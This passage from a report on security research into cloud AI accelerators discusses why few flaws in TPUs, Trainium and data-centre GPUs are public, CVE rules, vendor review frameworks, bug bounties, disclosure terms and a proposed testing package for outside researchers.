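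The few known flaws fit this explanation. CertiK studied a TPU in a phone that anyone can buy, and Ben Hai studied a driver that AWS gives its customers as source code, which probably helped. Outsiders found mistakes in the parts they could reach, while the parts inside the data centre have no comparable public record. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that access matters more than any special quality of the chips.

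Expense, effort and motivation also help explain the thin public record. A researcher who already knows CUDA can attack a new NVIDIA GPU with familiar tools, and the result will interest millions of owners. Studying Trainium requires new tools, rented hardware and perhaps months of work, and the audience is much smaller.

Contract terms probably explain less. AWS lets customers test the security of their own rented systems "without prior approval for listed services", and Google doesn't ask customers to notify it before testing. A researcher could rent two accounts and test whether one can affect the other, as Zhang and colleagues did with MIG. Both companies' standard terms forbid customers to reverse engineer the service, which could deter a university from taking apart Google's closed TPU library. But NVIDIA's licence has a similar rule, and many researchers have published attacks on its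 GPUs.

### CVE rules for cloud services

For years, the CVE programme's rules kept most cloud flaws out of its catalogue. Rule INC3 in MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* required whoever assigned a record to check whether the flaw was only in an online service. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, a flaw would generally get a record only if customers controlled the affected software or could install it. A flaw in a TPU's firmware would have failed that test because only Google could install the fix.

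The programme relaxed the rule in stages. According to a mailing-list message in The Mail Archive, for some time only the cloud company could create or request a record for its service. Under the current rules, no one may refuse a record just because the product runs in the cloud. The record must instead carry the label "exclusively-hosted-service" when customers can't run any affected product themselves. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the fourth version of the rules, which contains these provisions, to August 2024.

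The number of CVE records linked to AWS has risen sharply. stack.watch's *Aws Amazon Aws* counts 9 in 2023, 21 in 2024, 46 in 2025 and 209 in 2026 up to mid-November. The tracker's total is somewhat too high because it includes flaws in third-party software, such as PHP and the Linux kernel.

AWS now also records flaws that only it can fix. In October 2026 it disclosed that some users of Athena, its service for searching stored data, could have read the text of other customers' queries. AWS had already fixed the problem, and customers didn't have to do anything. Under the old rule, this flaw would probably have gone unrecorded.

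Google, too, announces flaws in the systems that run its cloud. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* had reached number 45 for 2026 by 29 June. In one bulletin that year, Google told customers about a flaw in the handling of virtual machines' memory, which it was fixing on its own machines worldwide.

The old CVE rules can therefore explain why nobody recorded flaws in early TPUs and Trainium chips, but they are a poor explanation for the lack of records since August 2024. They also don't explain why the Neuron driver has none, because customers install it themselves. A company can still find a flaw in its own chip and fix it without disclosing it, and outsiders can't request a record for a flaw they don't know about.

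### TPUs in customers' own data centres

Researchers might get better access if Google sells more TPUs for use in customers' own data centres. The Information reported in November 2025 that Google was offering this and that Meta was in talks to buy some. A buyer that runs the host machines could record traffic between them and the TPU, examine the firmware files and test how the chip responds to a hostile host, much as Gu and colleagues did with NVIDIA's H100.

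The first buyers would be very large companies with skilled security teams and enough money at stake to use them, but they may have to sign agreements that keep the results private. Other customers would then benefit only if Google fixed the flaws the buyers found, and the public record could stay thin.

University researchers would gain less at first. Google builds its current TPUs into liquid-cooled racks with special network links, so a laboratory couldn't plug one into a workstation as it can with an RTX A6000. Second-hand chips might become available after some years, as the mining cards did, unless Google requires buyers to return or destroy them. AWS's AI Factories, announced in December 2025, are more closed because AWS runs the Trainium chips it places in customers' data centres.

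Selling TPUs would also change what Google has to disclose. Customers who run their own TPUs would have to install security updates, and Google would need to explain why the updates were urgent. Customers might also want proof that nobody had altered the chips in transit, so Google would have to publish more about how a TPU starts up and proves its identity.

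## How vendors could support outside research

As a middle option between publishing a chip's internals and hiding them from everyone, vendors can share the documents with selected researchers who agree to keep them confidential and report flaws privately. Controlled access suits information that would help both attackers and defenders, because in Swire's model a vendor that can reach defenders privately has less reason to publish.

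Anderson's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 42,000 hours to find a remaining flaw under full secrecy, or 10,000 if NVIDIA published its documents. If NVIDIA gave the documents only to the outside testers, their 2,000 hours of testing would count in full, and an attacker still slowed fivefold would need 50,000 hours.

Controlled access is much better than publication but only slightly better than full secrecy. If AI cut the slowdown to twofold, the attacker would need 20,000 hours instead of 18,000. Controlled access would therefore have to attract more testing to make much difference, and it would lose its advantage if the documents leaked.

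### Hiring an independent reviewer

A vendor discloses least when it shows its code to one company under contract. Cloud companies used to commission separate audits of the same devices, so the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, created a common process, described in *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023). The vendor picks an approved reviewer, and they negotiate what it will examine. The reviewer reads the source code, the vendor fixes the flaws, and the reviewer checks the fixes.

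The vendor receives a detailed report, which usually stays under a non-disclosure agreement. The public gets a short report that lists the flaws with severity scores and identifies the exact firmware by its hash. A review can have up to three scopes:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and design, including secure boot and leftover debugging functions |
| 2 | Boundaries between parts of the device, including attestation and encrypted connections |
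| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, such as glitching |

Reviewers get far more access than any of the GPU researchers described above. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) list internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to the vendor's engineers. They also describe trying to get past one device's secure boot by disturbing its main chip, and they quickly showed that such an attack was plausible. NVIDIA might have learned of the problem with the GA100's fuses from such a review before it sold the chip.

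Through this process, NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security processor, and the developers fixed them before the report came out. AMI, which makes server firmware, has completed two reviews and published the short reports. In a separate bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in its EPYC server CPUs that its own staff and outside auditors had found. One could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip.

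None of these examples is a GPU. The Open Compute Project named AMD and Intel among the participating companies when it launched S.A.F.E., but web searches in early December 2026 found no S.A.F.E. report on a GPU. Such searches can miss files in a code repository, so one may exist.

The vendor's main costs are the reviewer's fees and its own engineers' time. Later reviews cost less because the reviewer can concentrate on what changed since the last version. The arrangement removes most of the worry about rivals and attackers, since the source code goes only to one company that has signed an agreement.

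But the vendor keeps considerable control. Kondziela and colleagues explain that reviews have no pass or fail result, and that the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. A vendor that dislikes the result of a review could therefore keep the review secret. The reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor supplied too little information, and the OCP can withdraw its approval from a careless reviewer. These rules do more to discourage bad reviews than narrow ones. A reviewer could do excellent work on the boot code without testing whether two customers who share the chip can spy on each other.

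The OCP has since written a companion standard, S.O.L.I.D., that addresses this gap (Hummel, 2026, *Requirements*). It requires that shared GPUs can be configured not to leak data between simultaneous users, and that the product offers a way to erase all user data between customers. The vendor must also have the design and source code reviewed under S.A.F.E. and publish the short report. A product that meets the standard can still contain known flaws, and each buyer decides whether they matter.

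Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* presents the standard as a baseline buyers can use to compare suppliers. The article promotes a review service, so its prediction of wide adoption may be too optimistic. Vendors have little reason to comply unless large customers insist. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could do so when they buy GPUs, though Google and Amazon would then face awkward questions about their own chips.

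### Joint testing with a customer

A customer with its own security staff has a stronger motive to find flaws than a reviewer paid by the vendor. Google (2024) describes how its Android Red Team worked with security specialists in Arm's GPU teams on the Mali, a GPU design that Arm licenses to makers of phone chips. The Red Team attacks Android products to find their weaknesses, and it regularly examines suppliers' closed source code in such projects.

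The two teams tested the Mali driver mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Arm helped Google describe the driver's latest commands to the fuzzing tool. Google adapted the driver to run in the cloud without a GPU so that it could run many more tests, and also ran tests on real Pixel phones. The fuzzing and a manual review uncovered two memory flaws, both in code that Google's Pixel team had added to the driver.

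The teams found another flaw in the GPU's firmware, CVE-2024-0153, by combining fuzzing, formal verification and manual analysis. When the firmware handled certain instructions, it copied register contents into a buffer. It checked the size first, but in rare conditions it still wrote past the end of the buffer. The teams used this flaw to take limited control of the firmware and then gain higher privileges in the phone's operating system.

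According to Google, exploiting this flaw would require a deep understanding of how the GPU executes instructions. An outsider might have found the flaw eventually, but access to Arm's engineers probably helped a great deal. Arm's fix appeared in Android's July 2024 security bulletin. Google also wrote nine tests that phone makers can use to check for missing earlier Mali driver fixes, which is useful because a fix protects users only after the phone maker installs it.

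Intel allowed something similar for TDX, which can provide the CPU side of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. Google's reviewers had access to Intel's source code and engineers for nine months, and the companies reported ten confirmed flaws in 2023. They also published a long technical report, so a confidentiality agreement needn't keep the findings secret permanently.

This measure would be more awkward for NVIDIA than it was for Arm. NVIDIA's largest customers could afford the best security teams, but some of them, including Google and Amazon, design competing chips. NVIDIA could give these competitors access only to the boot and attestation firmware, which reveals little about what makes the GPU fast, or it could choose a cloud company that doesn't design chips. Either way, universities could take part only if the customer invited them.

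### Research devices and virtual test environments

A vendor can let many more people test a product by giving them a version that is easier to examine. Apple has lent security researchers a special iPhone, the Security Research Device, since 2020. Researchers can run their own code on it with whatever permissions they choose, without first breaking Apple's protections. Apple selects the applicants and lends each phone for a renewable 12-month period.

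Apple said in 2023 that participants in its research phone programme had found 130 serious flaws since it set up the programme in 2019. It had paid for more than 100 reports, with a median reward of nearly $18,000. Some of these researchers would have found flaws on ordinary phones, so the figures don't measure how much the special phone helped. Researchers with easier access to a device can still be unaware of what some of its parts do. Participants had apparently not noticed the undocumented registers that attackers were using in Operation Triangulation, although the programme had been running for more than two years when Kaspersky discovered the attack.

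NVIDIA could make a research version of a data-centre GPU that runs modified firmware and records the messages between its security processors. With it, Gu and colleagues could have watched the GSP start SEC2, a step they had to leave unexplained. The card would need its own signing keys so that nobody could use research firmware on an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA would also have to accept that a lost card might expose its firmware. After guessing the key, Krohn's group learned a great deal about the CMP 170HX from the test version of its firmware.

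A virtual environment costs less to distribute than hardware because researchers can download it. In October 2024 Apple released one for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on private data from people's devices. Researchers can run the service's server software on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The release is a useful precedent for AI chips available only through the cloud, because Apple doesn't sell the servers.

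Arm supplies patches and instructions for testing its Mali driver in a virtual machine. A virtual machine is good for finding programming mistakes in a driver or firmware, but it can't reproduce the electrical disturbance behind Rowhammer or the exact timing of a shared cache. Researchers would therefore still need real chips to test the isolation of MIG partitions.

### Bounties and legal safe harbour

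Many companies pay for reports of flaws, but few pay for flaws in the GPUs that run large AI models. The table shows the public rules as they stood in April 2026 for AMD, Intel and Arm, and in November 2026 for NVIDIA:

| Company | GPU products covered | Top reward, hardware | Top reward, firmware | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Software toolkits only | Not listed | Not listed | None in its own rules |
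| AMD | Radeon RX 9000 cards and some CPUs with built-in graphics | $30,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Intel | Graphics products in general | $100,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Arm | Mali firmware and driver | Not listed | $20,000 | Yes |

AMD's bug bounty doesn't list its Instinct data-centre GPUs, and Intel's doesn't name its Gaudi AI accelerators, though it might cover them under another product type. NVIDIA pays between $150 and $15,000 for flaws in the CUDA Toolkit and in software that lets containers use a GPU. It also accepts reports about all its products, including GPUs, through an unpaid disclosure programme. According to Barlow's *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (2025), NVIDIA has private programmes as well. These might pay for GPU flaws, but their scope isn't public.

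What a bounty program excludes matters as much as how much it pays. Arm doesn't pay for side channels or covert channels, so its rules would have paid nothing for the leaks that researchers found between MIG partitions. AMD and Intel exclude attacks that involve opening the machine's case, which would rule out most work like Kate's. These exclusions save the companies from paying for leaks that may be hard to exploit, but they also discourage researchers from testing the isolation that cloud companies sell.

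A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Arm's is unusually clear. It treats such research as authorised and won't object if a researcher bypasses technical protections on products in the programme. AMD and Intel promise not to sue or call in law enforcement. None of these promises binds other companies, so a researcher who tests a GPU in another company's cloud needs that company's permission too.

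NVIDIA says in its disclosure programme that it doesn't regard testing within the rules as unauthorised. This isn't a promise not to sue, and it's unclear how the rules fit with the company's licence. For example, NVIDIA pays for reports of flaws in CUDA libraries, but the licence forbids users to decompile those libraries. NVIDIA would lose very little by adding an exception for good-faith security research, and it could still forbid companies to translate CUDA programs for rival chips.

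Google and AWS are harder to compare with these companies because they mostly rent out hardware. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in principle cover any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Cloud TPUs seem to qualify, but a researcher can't be sure that Google would pay for a flaw in the chip itself. Google has also said, in the NCC Group report by Anderson and colleagues, that it will extend its rewards to Private AI Compute. AWS accepts reports about its cloud through a public disclosure programme but has traditionally paid no rewards for them.

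Both companies have supported hardware research in other ways. In 2025 academics showed that a flaw disclosed in Intel CPUs in 2018 could still leak data between customers' virtual machines. SecurityWeek reported that Google provided a machine reserved for the team, where it could attack its own virtual machines without endangering other customers. The team stole a web server's private encryption key, and did so "without detailed knowledge of either host or guest", according to the description of its talk at WHY2025, a hacker conference.

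Google paid the team $151,515, the highest award its cloud programme had made. When Google Cloud launched the programme, it advertised a top award of $101,010. On AWS, the same attack leaked only non-sensitive data from the host. CyberScoop reported that Amazon had sponsored part of the work.

GPU researchers have received much less. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that Google paid $600 for GPUBreach. University of Toronto Mississauga confirms that Google made an award but doesn't give the amount. The CPU team received about 250 times as much, though the awards aren't directly comparable because the CPU team had stolen data on Google's own cloud, while the Toronto team demonstrated GPUBreach on a workstation card that Google doesn't make.

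Bounties also take up vendors' time, and AI has made this worse. On 5 October 2026, Arm paused new reports to its bounty for Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for starting devices securely, because people were sending in many more AI-assisted reports that described no real flaw (Arm, 2026). Since July, it had required a working demonstration with every report. The project's source code is public, which may have made such reports easy to generate. Arm's GPU bounty stayed open.

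### Terms that let vendors suppress findings

All four chip companies require bounty participants to get written consent before publishing a flaw. AMD requires this even when it rejects a report as out of scope, so in principle a researcher could receive no money, see no fix and still be barred from publishing. The requirement protects customers while AMD works on a fix, but AMD's rules set no date after which researchers may publish.

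*PAGE404* describes leaks between MIG partitions. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider the leaks a security issue, and the researchers published anyway. Researchers bound by the terms of NVIDIA's disclosure programme would have needed its permission to publish, so customers might never have learned about leaks that NVIDIA saw no need to fix.

Strict terms can also drive away skilled researchers. When Apple launched its research phone programme, the head of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, said the team couldn't take part. Apple reserved the right to choose the publication date, while Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

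A better agreement would let the vendor keep its source code and circuit designs confidential indefinitely, but allow the researcher to describe the flaw and its effects after an agreed date. Hardware flaws may need a delay of more than 90 days. The Toronto team waited almost four months before it published GPUThor, and a flaw that requires new firmware on thousands of servers might justify a longer wait. But the parties should agree on the limit before they know the findings, so that potential embarrassment doesn't influence it.

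### Published security specifications and register lists

A vendor can publish what its chip is supposed to protect without fully explaining how the chip works. For a GPU divided by MIG, a security specification could list every component the partitions share, state which memories the chip clears between customers, and name the side channels NVIDIA doesn't try to prevent. Researchers could then test each statement, and customers could see which protections they were buying.

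Arm has published something of this kind for its Mali driver. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* explains that apps communicate with the driver through a set of numbered commands, and that these commands had become a popular target. Most attacks on Android's kernel drivers since 2021 had been aimed at the GPU. But ordinary apps don't need all the commands. Arm therefore sorted them into three categories and now publishes the list with the driver:

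| Category | Purpose | Who can use them under Google's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | Normal operation | All apps |
| Instrumentation | Measuring performance and debugging | Developers' tools and apps marked for debugging |
| Restricted | GPU development, or no longer in use | No ordinary apps on finished products |

Google used the categories to write rules that block unnecessary commands. It first logged what the rules would have blocked, to avoid breaking legitimate apps, and then applied them more widely. An attacker can't reach a flaw behind a blocked command, even if nobody has discovered the flaw yet. Google hasn't said how many attacks this has stopped. Attackers learned little from the list, since Arm had already published the driver's source code.

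NVIDIA could do the same for the H100's control registers, beginning with the 1,042 exposed locations that puzzled Gu and colleagues. At first, it would only need to state in one line what each location contains, why the host needs it, and whether a customer's workload can change it. Researchers could then concentrate on the few that might leak something. NVIDIA's engineers presumably have this information already, so most of the work would be checking it and keeping it up to date.

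Attackers would also read a vendor's list of shared parts, and publishing it wouldn't fix the hardware. If NVIDIA had announced that MIG partitions shared a TLB, cloud companies could have given each customer with sensitive data a whole GPU. But they would have earned less from each card, and NVIDIA might have found MIG harder to sell. A vendor therefore has a commercial reason to keep the list vague, even when publishing it would help customers more than attackers.

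### Open roots of trust and firmware

The most open approach is for vendors to publish the design of a whole component. The best candidate is the root of trust, the small processor that checks the first firmware and holds the chip's identity. All the chip's other checks depend on it, and because it doesn't make AI models run faster, publishing its design would reveal little to rivals.

Caliptra is an open root of trust that chip makers can build into their CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. Hummel names it as the preferred root of trust for a complete server or other platform. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced in 2019, is a similar project for a separate security chip. Google said in February 2025 that factory production of OpenTitan chips had begun.

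NCC Group's review of Caliptra produced 26 findings, and every company that uses the shared design can benefit from the review and the fixes. Other researchers can also check the published report against the code. However, a serious flaw that everyone missed could affect several makers' chips at once.

Vendors can publish firmware source code without adopting a shared design. In 2023 AMD published the source code for the firmware behind SEV, its CPU feature for confidential computing, and Intel has published the source code for its TDX software. Customers who use an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode rely on one of these CPU features, but they also rely on GPU firmware whose code outsiders can't inspect. NVIDIA could publish the source code for the parts that handle boot and attestation and continue to sign the firmware.

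As in the H20 dispute, outsiders would also need to check that the published code matches the firmware on real chips. An open root of trust would help buyers worried about backdoors in the boot process more than those worried about other customers spying on them, because it doesn't show whether two customers share a cache.

### A minimum package for a cloud-only chip

Suppose a cloud company rents out an AI chip that nobody can buy. It wants outside researchers to test the chip without seeing its circuit designs or the methods that make it fast. It could give a few university groups this package:

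1. A server with the chip, cut off from other customers, on which the researchers control the host machine and two test accounts.
2. A short security specification that states what the chip clears between customers, which registers the host can reach, and who may load firmware.
3. Unencrypted copies of the chip's firmware, with a way to confirm that the server runs the same version as the chips customers rent.
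4. Written permission to reverse engineer everything supplied, and to publish findings after an agreed date.
5. Rewards for flaws in the hardware and firmware, including side channels.

The researchers could begin by checking whether one customer's data remains on the chip when the next customer uses it. Today an outsider can write a recognisable pattern into the chip's memory, give up the machine and rent another, but has no reliable way to tell whether the new machine contains the same chip, so not finding the pattern is very weak evidence that the memory was erased.

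On the research server, the first account would fill every memory it could reach with a known pattern, the company's normal software would hand the chip over, and the second account would look for the pattern. If each handover took ten minutes, the researchers could repeat this 1,000 times in a week. If they never found the pattern, they could be 95% confident that the clearing failed in less than about 0.3% of handovers, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. A cloud company that made 100,000 handovers a day could still have up to about 300 failures a day, so the researchers would also want to read the firmware that does the clearing. They should also test what happens after a crash, when a program hasn't cleared its own data.

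The package would make other tests possible:

| Question | What an outsider can do now | What the package would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Can a dishonest administrator read customers' data? | Very little, because the company controls the host | Act as the administrator, read every exposed register and record the traffic to the chip |
| Does the chip reject altered firmware? | Very little, because the company loads the firmware | Change one bit of a firmware file and see whether the chip starts |
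| Can someone bring back an old flaw? | Very little, for the same reason | Try to load an earlier, signed version |
| Can customers on neighbouring chips spy on each other? | Rent two machines and hope that they are close together | Run both accounts on chips with a known connection |

The company would have to give up a server's rental income for several months and pay engineers to answer questions. It would also risk a leak of its firmware, which attackers could search for mistakes. To limit that risk, it could let the researchers examine the firmware only on its own machines, though this would slow their work and let the company watch it.

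This would go further than the reserved machine Google provided for the CPU research, where the team worked inside its own virtual machines. It is still a minimum, because the specification wouldn't describe the chip's memory controllers or internal timing. Researchers looking for side channels would have to map those parts with microbenchmarks, much as Huerta and Cruz did with NVIDIA's cores.
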